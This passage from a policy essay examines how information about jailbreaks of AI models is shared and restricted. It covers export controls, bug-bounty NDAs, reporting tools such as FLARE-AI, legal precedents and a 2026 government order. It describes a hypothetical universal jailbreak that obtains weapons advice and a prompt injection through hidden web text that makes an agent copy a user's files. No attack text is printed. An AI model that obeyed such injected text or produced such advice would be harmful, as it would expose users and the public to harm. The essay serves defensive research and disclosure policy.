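The case is good evidence that unclear rules can stop defensive work, because HP had lawyers, money and a direct interest in running the contest. A smaller organisation might have gone ahead in Japan without consulting a lawyer, or cancelled without telling anyone. The case is weaker evidence against the 2013 controls themselves. HP had sponsored the contest in Vancouver that spring and planned to return, because both HP and the organiser found Canada's version of the same controls much clearer.

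European Union countries had applied the controls since the start of 2015. British officials interpreted them narrowly, telling Privacy International that nobody needed a licence to report a flaw and that the controls did not cover zero-days or fuzzers, which look for flaws by feeding a program unusual inputs. The exploit broker VUPEN, however, contended that all exploits now needed licences. It did not answer Privacy International's letters asking why.

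In May 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation was still asking researchers hindered by the European rules to come forward. If the rules had caused serious disruption, it might have had examples to cite by then. But the rules had been in force for only five months, and a researcher who decides not to send an email leaves little evidence.

These differences matter for anyone who wants countries to agree on rules for jailbreaks. The same text led to a narrow reading in Britain, a workable procedure in Canada and a cancelled sponsorship in Japan. A researcher who shares an attack with colleagues in several countries has to satisfy every government involved, so the strictest or least clear rule may limit what she sends.

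### How the members repaired the rule

In March 2016 the US commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, announced that the United States had asked the other members to remove the control on technology for developing intrusion software. All 41 members had to agree, and they did not do so that year. In December 2017 they kept the control but agreed to three changes, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes.

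The most important change exempted technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The members also narrowed the control on tools from those designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software to those designed for its "command and control". This probably freed most sandboxes from the control, because they watch malicious software but do not direct attacks with it. The last change excluded products that only provide basic software updates.

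Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who took part in the negotiations, wrote in The Hill that every member except the United States had already put the 2013 controls into national law. She considered the exemption important because people could now share such details across borders without a licence, according to The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017). In *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Hinck (2018) also credited the United States with winning exceptions for research.

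The bureau published a new American rule in October 2021 that took effect in March 2022. The rule added License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets people send most controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception excludes embargoed countries, and it is much narrower for government users in countries on several lists and for private users in countries on the two strictest of those lists. Nobody may rely on it if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the item on a computer system without its owner's authorisation.

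The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) covers many of the situations that worried researchers in 2015. Leaving aside embargoed countries and military exploits, the results for the researcher with the German flaw are as follows.

| What she sends abroad | Licence under the 2015 proposal? | Licence since March 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit code alone | No | No |
| What causes the flaw and how she found it | No | No |
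| How to build a reliable exploit, for publication | No | No |
| The same explanation in confidence, to the company that will fix the flaw | Yes | No |
| The same explanation in confidence, to a German colleague with no part in the fix | Yes | No |
| The same explanation in confidence, to a private researcher with no part in the fix, in a country on one of the strictest lists | Yes | Yes |

The new rule removes most of the advantage the 2015 proposal gave publication. The researcher can now explain the attack to the German company in confidence, even if nobody publishes it. Arce's administrator can receive the testing tool from headquarters, because the exception covers transfers within American companies, except in embargoed countries. Bratus can speak more freely with most of his foreign students, because the limits on private users do not apply to conversations inside the United States.

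The public response also suggests that the changes worked. The 2015 proposal drew almost 300 comments, while the 2021 rule drew 12 (Federal Register, 2022). Some researchers may have lost interest after six years, and several of the 12 comments included complaints that the rule was complicated. But a rule that still threatened everyday research would surely have drawn more opposition.

The bureau estimated that compliance would cost only $2,520 a year. One commenter called this a gross underestimate but offered no other figure. The paperwork may well be small, since exporters made 980 shipments in 2020 in the older product categories that the rule affects, and only 120 of these, worth about $1.9 million, went to countries on the two strictest lists. But HP's reported legal bill suggests that finding out whether a licence is necessary can cost more than the paperwork, and researchers who need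 no licence may still have to pay a lawyer to confirm it.

### Whom the exemption leaves out

The exemption for vulnerability disclosure applies only if the recipient is responsible for "conducting or coordinating remediation" and the purpose of sharing is to resolve the flaw. The bureau's examples of such recipients include software developers, network administrators, bug bounty organisations and emergency response teams. An emergency response team in a small country qualifies as easily as a large software company, and neither needs a membership or a paid subscription.

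A researcher who studies attacks in general may not qualify. Commenters told the bureau that people often share exploits for reasons other than fixing a particular flaw, and asked it to exempt this routine sharing. The bureau declined to change the rule, replying that it did not control much of what the commenters had in mind, such as describing attackers' tactics or naming vulnerable products. This was a fair reply for general descriptions, but it did not help people who exchange detailed methods for building exploits.

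The gap matters because such researchers often develop defences that work against whole families of attack. Bratus said that in his own research he collected detailed accounts of individual attacks, looked for what they had in common and then designed protection against the general type. This work did not make him responsible for fixing any particular product.

A gate for jailbreaks that copied the exemption would have a similar gap. The makers of Model M and any company whose model had the same weakness would qualify. A Chinese developer of an open-weight model could also qualify, although the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement did not include such companies. But an academic who builds safeguards for many models, without being responsible for any of them, might be turned away. The scheme could add a second route for people who can show they are working on a general defence, but it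 would have to check their purpose as well as their job.

The American rule also requires exporters to do some of the checking themselves, because they may need a licence if a recipient is acting for a government on one of the bureau's lists. One company warned that its staff would have to look into the government ties of foreign researchers and bounty hunters before talking to them, which would discourage cooperation. The bureau accepted that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement to stop those governments from obtaining controlled items through intermediaries.

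The worry about intermediaries is reasonable, as Conti's purchase of Cobalt Strike showed. But an individual researcher can't easily find out whether a stranger advises a foreign ministry. Large companies can pay for such checks, while an independent researcher may guess or write only to people she already knows. A central scheme for jailbreaks could at least do each check once and share the result with everyone who relies on it.

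### Whether a jailbreak is intrusion software

The Model M jailbreak probably falls outside the 2013 definition. A prompt is text, which officials might not regard as software. The jailbreak defeats a protection and gets the model to write an answer its maker wanted to block, but it does not extract someone's data or alter a program's execution in any obvious way.

Other attacks on AI models come closer to meeting the definition. If hidden text on a web page makes an AI agent copy its user's files to a stranger, the result looks much like spyware. A program that automatically generates such attacks might count as a controlled tool. The definition was written for conventional programs, whose intended path of execution is easier to identify. A language model normally follows instructions from outside, so it is unclear what its "standard" path would be.

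Governments that wrote a new definition for attacks on AI models would face the same difficulty that Bratus and colleagues identified. Developers use jailbreaks to test safeguards, and the text of a prompt doesn't show whether the sender is a tester or a criminal. A definition broad enough to cover every dangerous prompt would also cover the daily work of safety teams. The Wassenaar members eventually addressed this problem by exempting certain purposes and recipients. A law on jailbreaks would need similar exemptions from the start, or legislators could spend years adding them, as the Wassenaar members and the United States did.

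### Whether the controls reduced spyware sales

The evidence doesn't show that the controls did much to keep spyware from repressive governments, which makes the burden on defenders harder to accept. Ruiu, the contest organiser, told Threatpost that Wassenaar "stops the good guys and doesn't do diddly to the bad guys", though the evidence is less one-sided than that.

The controls reached the companies they were meant for. In 2015 Hacking Team said it was complying with the new licensing rules, and German authorities confirmed they had received applications to export spyware. Before 2015, such a company could often sell abroad without government approval. A licensing requirement at least gives officials a reason to ask who the customer is and a chance to refuse. But it is hard to tell whether the controls changed who received the spyware without knowing how many applications officials refused,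 and for which countries.

Just Security reported that, in response to the Wassenaar changes, VUPEN announced it would sell exploits only to approved government agencies in approved countries. This may have made little difference, because VUPEN already claimed to sell only to NATO governments and their partners. Publicly adopting a strict policy also improves a broker's reputation.

Hacking Team's history doesn't settle the question. The company dropped Sudan before the European controls took effect and suspended its Ethiopian customer afterwards, but in both cases outside investigators seem to have had more influence than licensing officials. Its staff then discussed a new Ethiopian contract, which suggests that they still considered such a sale possible despite the need for a licence.

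Privacy International said in 2015 that export controls had proven effective in stopping sales of spying tools to the most repressive governments, but its article gives no examples or figures to support this. Anderson and the five groups were more cautious, writing that controls would not end the trade or affect producers in countries outside the arrangement. But they thought the most sophisticated products often came from member countries. If so, refusing a licence could at least leave a repressive government with less sophisticated spyware.

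The trade in intrusion software survived the controls. Ten years after the European controls began, a surveillance company's customer was using the Coruna exploits, and Hacking Team's successor, Memento Labs, was still in business. The market might have been larger without the controls, so these cases don't show that the controls had no effect.

The scope of the controls also limited what governments could achieve. The controls cover the systems that deliver and direct spyware but, at least as British and American officials read them, not exploits themselves, so a broker that sells only exploits may fall outside them. Operation Zero is in Russia, which belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but a sale to the Russian government is not an export. Governments could close part of this gap by controlling exploits directly, but that would bring back the problem with samples that the British officials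 had tried to avoid.

Export licensing is also better suited to regulating spyware companies than people who trade jailbreaks. A spyware company needs customers to be able to find it, and it usually has an office, staff and bank accounts that officials can inspect, whereas someone selling the Model M prompt abroad needs only a messaging account. Universities and established companies would be the most likely to apply for licences, and they are also the groups a defender would most want to hear from quickly.

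## What restriction costs people who test AI models

Export controls affect researchers who share attacks abroad, but people who test AI models usually encounter a company's rules first. Each AI company decides whether to accept reports of jailbreaks, what the finder must sign and whom they may tell. Companies use these rules partly to keep effective attacks private, but the rules also restrict people who want to report attacks or build defences against them.

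### Reporting one jailbreak in 2026

Suppose that in August 2026 the Model M researcher is working alone, without a university or company affiliation. She finds that her universal jailbreak also gets weapons advice from several real companies' models. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer definite routes for reporting it.

OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty in March that pays for flaws such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent. It excludes jailbreaks and refers people who find them to private programmes. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its private programme for biological risks permanent. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA. The test is also narrow. The April version, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, required a single prompt to get answers to five set questions on biological safety without triggering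 moderation. A jailbreak that produced chemical weapons advice but failed on one of the five questions would have earned a partial award at most.

Anthropic runs a similar closed programme for weapons, and an open one for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking.

| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, weapons | Anthropic, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
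| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payment | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Up to $25,000 in an earlier round | None |
| Who grades it | OpenAI, by an unpublished rubric | Anthropic, by an unpublished rubric | Anthropic, which has published a draft scale |
| Telling another affected company | Unclear without consent | Unclear without consent | Allowed |
| Telling the public | Only with consent | Only with consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the timing is agreed |

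Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* reports the earlier payment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the NDAs also keep finders from telling governments what they found.

Her other reports would probably go worse. Google's separate bounty for AI flaws excludes jailbreaks, SecurityWeek reported, and Google prefers people to report them through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither let them explain how a jailbreak works, and neither came with a promise that anyone would act. Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from their bounties, and SpaceXAI's safety address sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply.

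Anthropic's security bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic also promises in the policy to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow its rules, but it is unclear whether either promise covers jailbreaks, because the programme excludes them. Since the email address exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that someone outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak.

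### What 264 vendors' policies cover

To survey the whole industry, Piao and colleagues took 264 companies from lists of AI products published by the research firm Gartner. For each company, they searched bounty platforms, the web and the standard file in which websites give security contacts. They found no policy and no contact address for 96 companies, or 36%. They may have missed a few policies or addresses, but an outside tester would probably miss them too.

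The 36% of companies without a channel overstates the problem for jailbreaks, because the figure was only 8% among companies that provide AI models. It was 68% among companies selling data science platforms, where jailbreaks matter less. However, a company with a channel may still refuse jailbreaks. Most policies don't mention them, so the finder has to guess. Only 11 vendors' policies did, and three of those accepted them, which makes the 27% acceptance rate a shaky estimate for the industry. The data also end in August 2025, before Anthropic opened its hacking programme.

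Piao and colleagues collected companies' published reasons for excluding AI flaws from bounties. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. OpenAI said that problems with models are not separate flaws it can fix directly, and Meta objected that some can't be reproduced consistently. Google's first point makes sense in ordinary security, where the victim is usually another user. It makes less sense for weapons advice, because the user is the attacker and the victims are outside the session. The other objections are better reasons for not paying a standard bounty than for not reading a report.

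### Why companies ask for silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs can keep a jailbreak private until the company has fixed it, but they object to how much the contracts cover and how long they last. Anthropic's weapons programme forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without consent, and OpenAI's NDA covers every prompt, output, finding and message. Software embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, during which the finder could still warn other affected companies privately.

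If a jailbreak has no clean fix, an embargo would have no natural end, so a company has good reason to keep the prompt secret for longer. That reason doesn't justify barring a researcher from announcing, after a fix, that the jailbreak existed and how long the company took to deal with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the NDAs now protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

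They also suspect that companies fear a written record of a danger could later help someone prove negligence in a lawsuit. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm, and later backed away from it.

Anthropic runs its hacking programme without an NDA, which weakens the case for such broad contracts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, not to the severity of the risk. Anthropic announced the programme as Fable 5 returned from its government-ordered suspension (Quartz, 2026), which is consistent with their explanation. But weapons jailbreaks may also need stricter handling. The transcript that proves one works can contain dangerous instructions, whereas a software maker can often patch a flaw that a jailbroken model finds. This justifies tight control of weapons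 prompts and outputs, but it is a poor reason to stop the finder from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

The open programme's own drawback is that it pays nothing. Anthropic itself has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on a black market. Even OpenAI's $50,000 is less than a third of the top reward in its bug bounty, now $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

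Some capable testers may refuse to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked Barton-Cooper and Gleave's readers why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, perhaps without pay. A commenter on the forum Hacker News wrote that OpenAI's biology programme was well within their interests but that an NDA was "a lot to ask", though one comment can't show how common that view is.

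### What outside research loses

A researcher who signs an NDA can help a company fix a problem, but other researchers can't check the result. Suppose the company announces that it has blocked a jailbreak she reported. Without the prompt, outside researchers can't test whether a slight variation still works, or whether the original was as serious as she claimed. Academics who design safeguards have to test them on older, public attacks. If those are easier to stop than the secret ones, the safeguards will look better than they are. These losses follow from the NDAs, but they are hard to estimate while the attacks remain secret.

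Permission to test also affects what researchers can study. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines how the wording of instructions affects red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The researchers tested only models that a licence or an institution allowed them to attack, so their results may not apply to models whose makers forbid such tests. They also cut their printed examples short before the dangerous steps, and offer the material on request to other researchers and the affected developers' safety teams. This still restricts access, but less than an NDA that covers every finding.

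*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) explains why people in computer security came to value published attacks. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system for secret military messages should remain secure even if the enemy knew how it worked. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a design can make an attacker's job harder, but warn that its makers may come to rely on secrecy and neglect other protection. Published attacks teach other designers what to avoid.

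Hall and colleagues don't want every detail published at once. They say that people in security generally favour disclosure in stages and expect a paper about an attack to offer fixes or some wider insight. For Model M, their argument is much stronger for publishing the method after a fix than for publishing a prompt that still works. If no fix is possible, publication can still warn other designers.

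JailbreakBench requires people who submit attacks to release them, so anyone can compare two defences against the same prompts. The usual objection is that developers could train their models on published prompts, which is the reason MLCommons gives for keeping its own private.

Benchmark maintainers could get some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by keeping their current prompts private and releasing them when they replace them. Researchers would then have real attacks to study, though only after a delay. The maintainers would still have to withhold any prompt that gets weapons advice from a model people use.

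Closed programmes can also keep newcomers out. A student may lack the affiliation and experience that OpenAI asks about, and people get that experience by testing models. In Piao and colleagues' study, 38% of the policies that mention AI restrict who may take part, often because of nationality or export controls. Anthropic's security bounty excludes anyone who lives in a country under US sanctions.

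People in poorer countries may find it especially hard to work without pay or to hire a lawyer to read an NDA. But $50,000 would buy much more in Lagos than in San Francisco, so a paid programme with open admission might attract many testers whom AI companies now overlook. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on whom the company accepts, so it is unclear how many testers from poorer countries its programme already attracts.

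### Fear of bans and lawsuits

Researchers who never sign an NDA can still be restricted by a company's terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that leading companies' terms forbid people to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security. Those who do so risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) adds that researchers or their institutions must keep checking terms that may change during a project.

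It is much less clear how often these fears stop work on AI. The best evidence is about security research in general. Lawfare describes researchers who abandoned projects, withheld findings or avoided whole subjects because of legal risk. *Under Pressure*, a pilot survey by Doe and Whittaker (2026), found that half of the security researchers and journalists who responded had received at least one legal threat. Most did not retract or change their work.

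There seems to be no comparable survey of people who test AI models, so nobody knows how many have lost accounts or given up a project. The open letter is good evidence that many researchers want protection, but not that companies often punish them. The most cautious people may never start testing, and a survey of active testers would miss them.

Lawfare also describes "stockpiling", in which researchers find flaws but keep them secret for fear of legal trouble. Their collections then become attractive to hackers. If this happens with jailbreaks, strict rules could increase the risk they are meant to reduce. A jailbreak kept secret on a researcher's laptop could leak, and the model's maker would not know to work on a fix.

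Some other costs are still predictions. After the US government's order on Fable 5, security experts warned that AI companies afraid of punishment might remove abilities that defenders rely on, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* describes a possible chilling effect from proposed US state laws. A Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to treat cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model" as critical incidents. A developer might respond by cutting off researchers whose work looks like an attack. But the bills regulate developers, not researchers, and some may never pass.

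### Narrower NDAs and legal protection

A narrower NDA is probably the easiest remedy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that companies could keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Finders could also tell governments and other affected companies. The Model M researcher could then publish the broad type of her attack and get credit for it, and the public could learn how long the fix took.

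Others still could not reproduce her result, because the prompt would stay secret. Even the broad type of attack might help someone find a variation, so the company would want to block the whole family before she publishes. Both problems seem tolerable compared with permanent silence, and Anthropic's hacking programme already allows more disclosure than this.

A legal safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue people who test its products in good faith, would help researchers who have signed no agreement with the company. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to close their accounts. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025), writing on behalf of a group of 34 authors, asked AI developers to protect outside researchers better. None of the ten state bills includes a safe harbour for security research done with AI.

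Many companies already offer researchers some legal protection. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. But a clause tied to a bounty programme may not protect someone who tests for jailbreaks the programme excludes. Under its security policy, Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith.

Companies could fix the first problem by stating that the clause covers jailbreaks. Protecting testers' accounts would be harder, because a criminal can claim to be a tester. A company could ask testers to register in advance, but people without an employer might then have trouble getting protection. It may be fairer to require testers to promptly report what they find and keep harmful outputs private. An honest tester can easily do both, and the company can still investigate anyone who doesn't.

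### FLARE-AI and a shared clearinghouse

Even with better contracts, the Model M researcher would still have to contact every affected company herself. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them, and warn affected companies and government bodies at the same time. It would set a limited embargo, pay finders from a fund supplied by the companies, and publish figures on how quickly each model's developer fixes jailbreaks.

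FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, is an early attempt at part of this. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. They then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The FLARE-AI form begins by asking whether the flaw has caused harm and whether someone malicious could use it. It also asks about child sexual abuse material, and sends those cases to the proper authorities because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Other reporters must complete only six fields but can fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format and suggests which developers, security agencies and databases should get it, though the reporter makes the final choice.

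Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which reduces the risk that a hacker could steal a large collection of unfixed attacks, but the organisations that receive a report still have copies. CERT/CC is one of them. Its experts will review reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

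When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had tested early versions by reporting real flaws, and their comments led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether the system increases reporting or helps companies respond faster, leaving that to later work. Even with a better form, companies can still decline to act on jailbreaks. Staff from Google and Meta advised on the design, but both companies exclude jailbreaks from their bounties.

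Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their clearinghouse to check the identity of everyone who submits a report, while FLARE-AI accepts anonymous reports. Anonymity seems better for a first report, because an identity check can't keep an attack from the person who found it. People who fear a lawsuit may also report only if they can stay anonymous. The clearinghouse could ask for the finder's name later, if the finder wanted to be paid or to see attacks that other people had found.

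## Enforcing the restriction

A scheme for sharing jailbreaks can set rules only for the people who join it. If other people get hold of the Model M prompt, whether anyone can punish them depends mostly on how they got it.

| Who has the prompt | What could apply |
|---|---|
| An approved recipient who passes it on | The NDA, and possibly trade-secret law |
| A thief who breaks into a recipient's computer | Computer-crime law, and possibly trade-secret law |
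| A foreign broker who buys a stolen copy | Sanctions, and criminal charges if police can reach the broker |
| Someone who finds the jailbreak alone and posts it anonymously | The AI company's terms of service, if it can identify the account |

### Contracts, criminal law and sanctions

An NDA binds only the person who signs it, so someone who finds the same jailbreak outside a bounty programme can publish it that day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many do.

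Even for people who sign the contract, the usual penalty for breaking it is loss of access. Microsoft expelled the firm that leaked its code in 2012, and UK Biobank suspended three institutions. Losing access hurts a security firm that needs next month's warnings, but not someone who wanted a single prompt and already has it. The group running the scheme could also sue, but if it shares jailbreaks for free, it would struggle to show that a leak cost it money. Most of the people harmed would not be parties to the contract.

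Criminal law carries heavier penalties. Peter Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets and got 87 months in prison for selling his employer's exploits, according to Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026). American trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it so. Williams's employer sold its exploits and kept them on a closed network, so it easily met both conditions. A jailbreak scheme's vetting and NDAs would probably count as reasonable steps, but a prompt that nobody sells may not have value that comes from its secrecy. The law also allows anyone to discover the same secret independently.

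Computer-crime law covers a thief who breaks into the scheme's server. It is less useful against an approved recipient, because the US Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the main federal statute does not cover people who misuse information they were entitled to obtain.

Sanctions can affect brokers whom the police cannot arrest. When the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, the Russian company that bought Williams's exploits, it also sanctioned the owner, his assistant and related companies in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. The sanctions freeze any of their property that is in the United States or held by Americans, who must report it. This makes it harder for the broker to buy from Americans or use American banks. But a broker who has Russian customers and pays in cryptocurrency may own little that the Treasury can freeze. The Treasury also has to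 know whom to name, so it can't sanction an anonymous forum account.

### Finding out who leaked

The people running a scheme can't expel or sue a leaker they haven't identified. One way to identify leakers is to give each recipient a slightly different copy. If eight phrases in the Model M prompt each have two wordings that work equally well, the researcher can make 256 distinct copies (2⁸), which is enough for 200 recipients. If a copy appears on a forum, she can look up who received it. The maker of Brute Ratel, a security-testing tool, traced a leaked licence in a similar way.

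A careful leaker would reword the prompt first, as Williams removed identifying details from the exploits he sold. Extra marks help against this. With 20 such phrases, two randomly assigned copies differ in ten places on average, so a leaker who changed only one or two could usually still be identified. But the researcher would have to check that every version works, and recipients who compared their copies could find the marks. A match also identifies only the copy, which a thief may have taken from an innocent person's laptop.

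Logs of who opened a file can narrow the list of suspects, but they don't record what people did afterwards. They also have to be kept for years, since a leak may go unnoticed for that long. Williams's employer learned of one two and a half years after his first sale.

The maker of Model M can also keep logs of how people use the model. Anthropic requires customers to let it retain data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can study and block jailbreaks, a policy that Anthropic admits has hurt its goodwill with customers. The maker can use such logs to detect an attack by someone who found the jailbreak on their own, which it can't do with marked copies. But if nobody notices an attack until 40 days later, the logs of it may already have been deleted.

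The strictest option is to let recipients see the prompt only on the scheme's own computers, but a reader could still photograph the screen or remember the idea. Returning only scores is safer but of little use to an engineer who has to understand the attack. The best combination is probably marked copies for the few people who must read the prompt and scores for everyone else.

### Whether a government can forbid publication

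None of this stops a stranger from posting a jailbreak, so a government might try to ban publication. In the United States, the closest precedents come from the 1990s, when exporting encryption software generally required a licence. Posting code online counted as an export because foreigners could download it.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish the code, a mathematical paper about it and a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, though it dropped that requirement for the paper after he sued. A federal appeals panel in the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two to one, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999).

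The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so the First Amendment protected it as speech. The licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission to speak, and American courts are very reluctant to allow that. Officials had almost unlimited discretion. They could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline for deciding, and an applicant who was refused could not go to court.

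The government had argued that code is different from other writing because it can control a computer. The majority replied that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, much like today's prompts, and that this should not give officials the power to license speech. But it called its ruling narrow and said that much software is not expressive. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool, since most people who export it want to use it, not discuss it.

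The ruling has no force as precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it that September so that more judges could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before they did. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the new rules loosened oversight of open-source encryption, and the appeals court sent the case back in April 2000. The case ended in 2003. Bernstein (2003) reported in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* that a government lawyer told the court that officials would not enforce several parts of the rules.

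The ruling in a second case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), stood. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing code but said an electronic version could need a licence. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score that most people can't read. It added that courts should consider what code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to prove that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". The judges left that question to the lower court.

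The Model M prompt has a better claim to be speech than Snuffle did, because anyone who reads English can understand it. But the dissenter's argument also applies, since most people who copied the prompt would want to use it. A court would probably accept that preventing weapons attacks is an important aim, but officials would find it harder to prove that a ban would help much if attackers could soon find another universal jailbreak.

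Attack programs may be easier to restrict. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a different appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order that barred a hacker magazine from posting a program for decrypting DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. The case depended on a copyright law against tools that defeat copy protection, and a model's refusals probably do not count as copy protection.

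It is unclear how a court would treat a ban on publishing jailbreaks. A law with clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge would avoid the faults the *Bernstein* panel found. Police would still have to identify an anonymous poster, and by then other people would have copied the post.

### Laws and bills on attacks against AI models

The United States does not appear to have a federal law, or a prominent bill, that specifically forbids publishing attacks on AI models. In August, the law firm Steptoe's tracker of AI legislation in Congress (2026) listed only one enacted law, on intimate images published without consent. The tracker is selective, so it may omit a minor bill.

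Two other bills target companies and their models, and neither would prohibit someone from posting the Model M prompt. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require leading developers to be able to shut down their models and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet.

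General criminal laws might still apply in some countries. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data in the belief that someone is likely to use it for hacking. That could cover supplying a prompt that gets a model to write attack code, but probably not one that gets it to give weapons advice.

### China's rules on reporting flaws

China has gone further in controlling information about software flaws. Rules that took effect in September 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The rules also generally forbid publishing a flaw before a fix is ready, or giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw under these rules is unclear.

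If it does, the rules could conflict with an NDA. Suppose the Model M researcher warns a Chinese developer that her prompt also works on its open-weight model. The developer signs an NDA, tests the prompt and confirms that it works. Because the developer now knows of a flaw in its own product, it has two days to tell the ministry, whatever the NDA requires. A stricter contract can't solve this, because a contract can't remove a legal duty.

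The conflict is less clear for a firm that only receives a warning about someone else's product. FDD, a Washington think tank, says the duty to report flaws covers researchers as well as software companies, but the rules require only product makers to report and encourage others to do so. FDD also points to a 2017 law that requires Chinese companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, so a firm that isn't required to report a flaw might still have to disclose it on request.

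The evidence about what happens to reported flaws is mostly circumstantial. FDD says many Chinese companies voluntarily report flaws, for money, to a database run by the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that a rise in Chinese groups' use of zero-days probably reflected the first full year of the new rules. That is plausible, but the groups could also have become better at finding flaws, or investigators better at spotting attacks. FDD's other main examples are the Exchange and SharePoint attacks, but nobody has proved that a leak caused either.

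Microsoft responded to the risk by giving firms in such countries less detail and sending it later. A scheme for sharing jailbreaks could do the same, though this would delay the fix for some of the most widely used open-weight models. Or it could send the full prompt and assume that the Chinese government will see it. That might be acceptable for a jailbreak that helps only amateurs, since a state's own hackers would gain little from it.

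### The US order on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government responded to a jailbreak by restricting the models instead of information about the attack. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about another subject, then spoke to the treasury secretary. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

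The next afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for approved security teams, which had fewer safeguards. Soon after five o'clock, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by ten that evening it had shut both models off.

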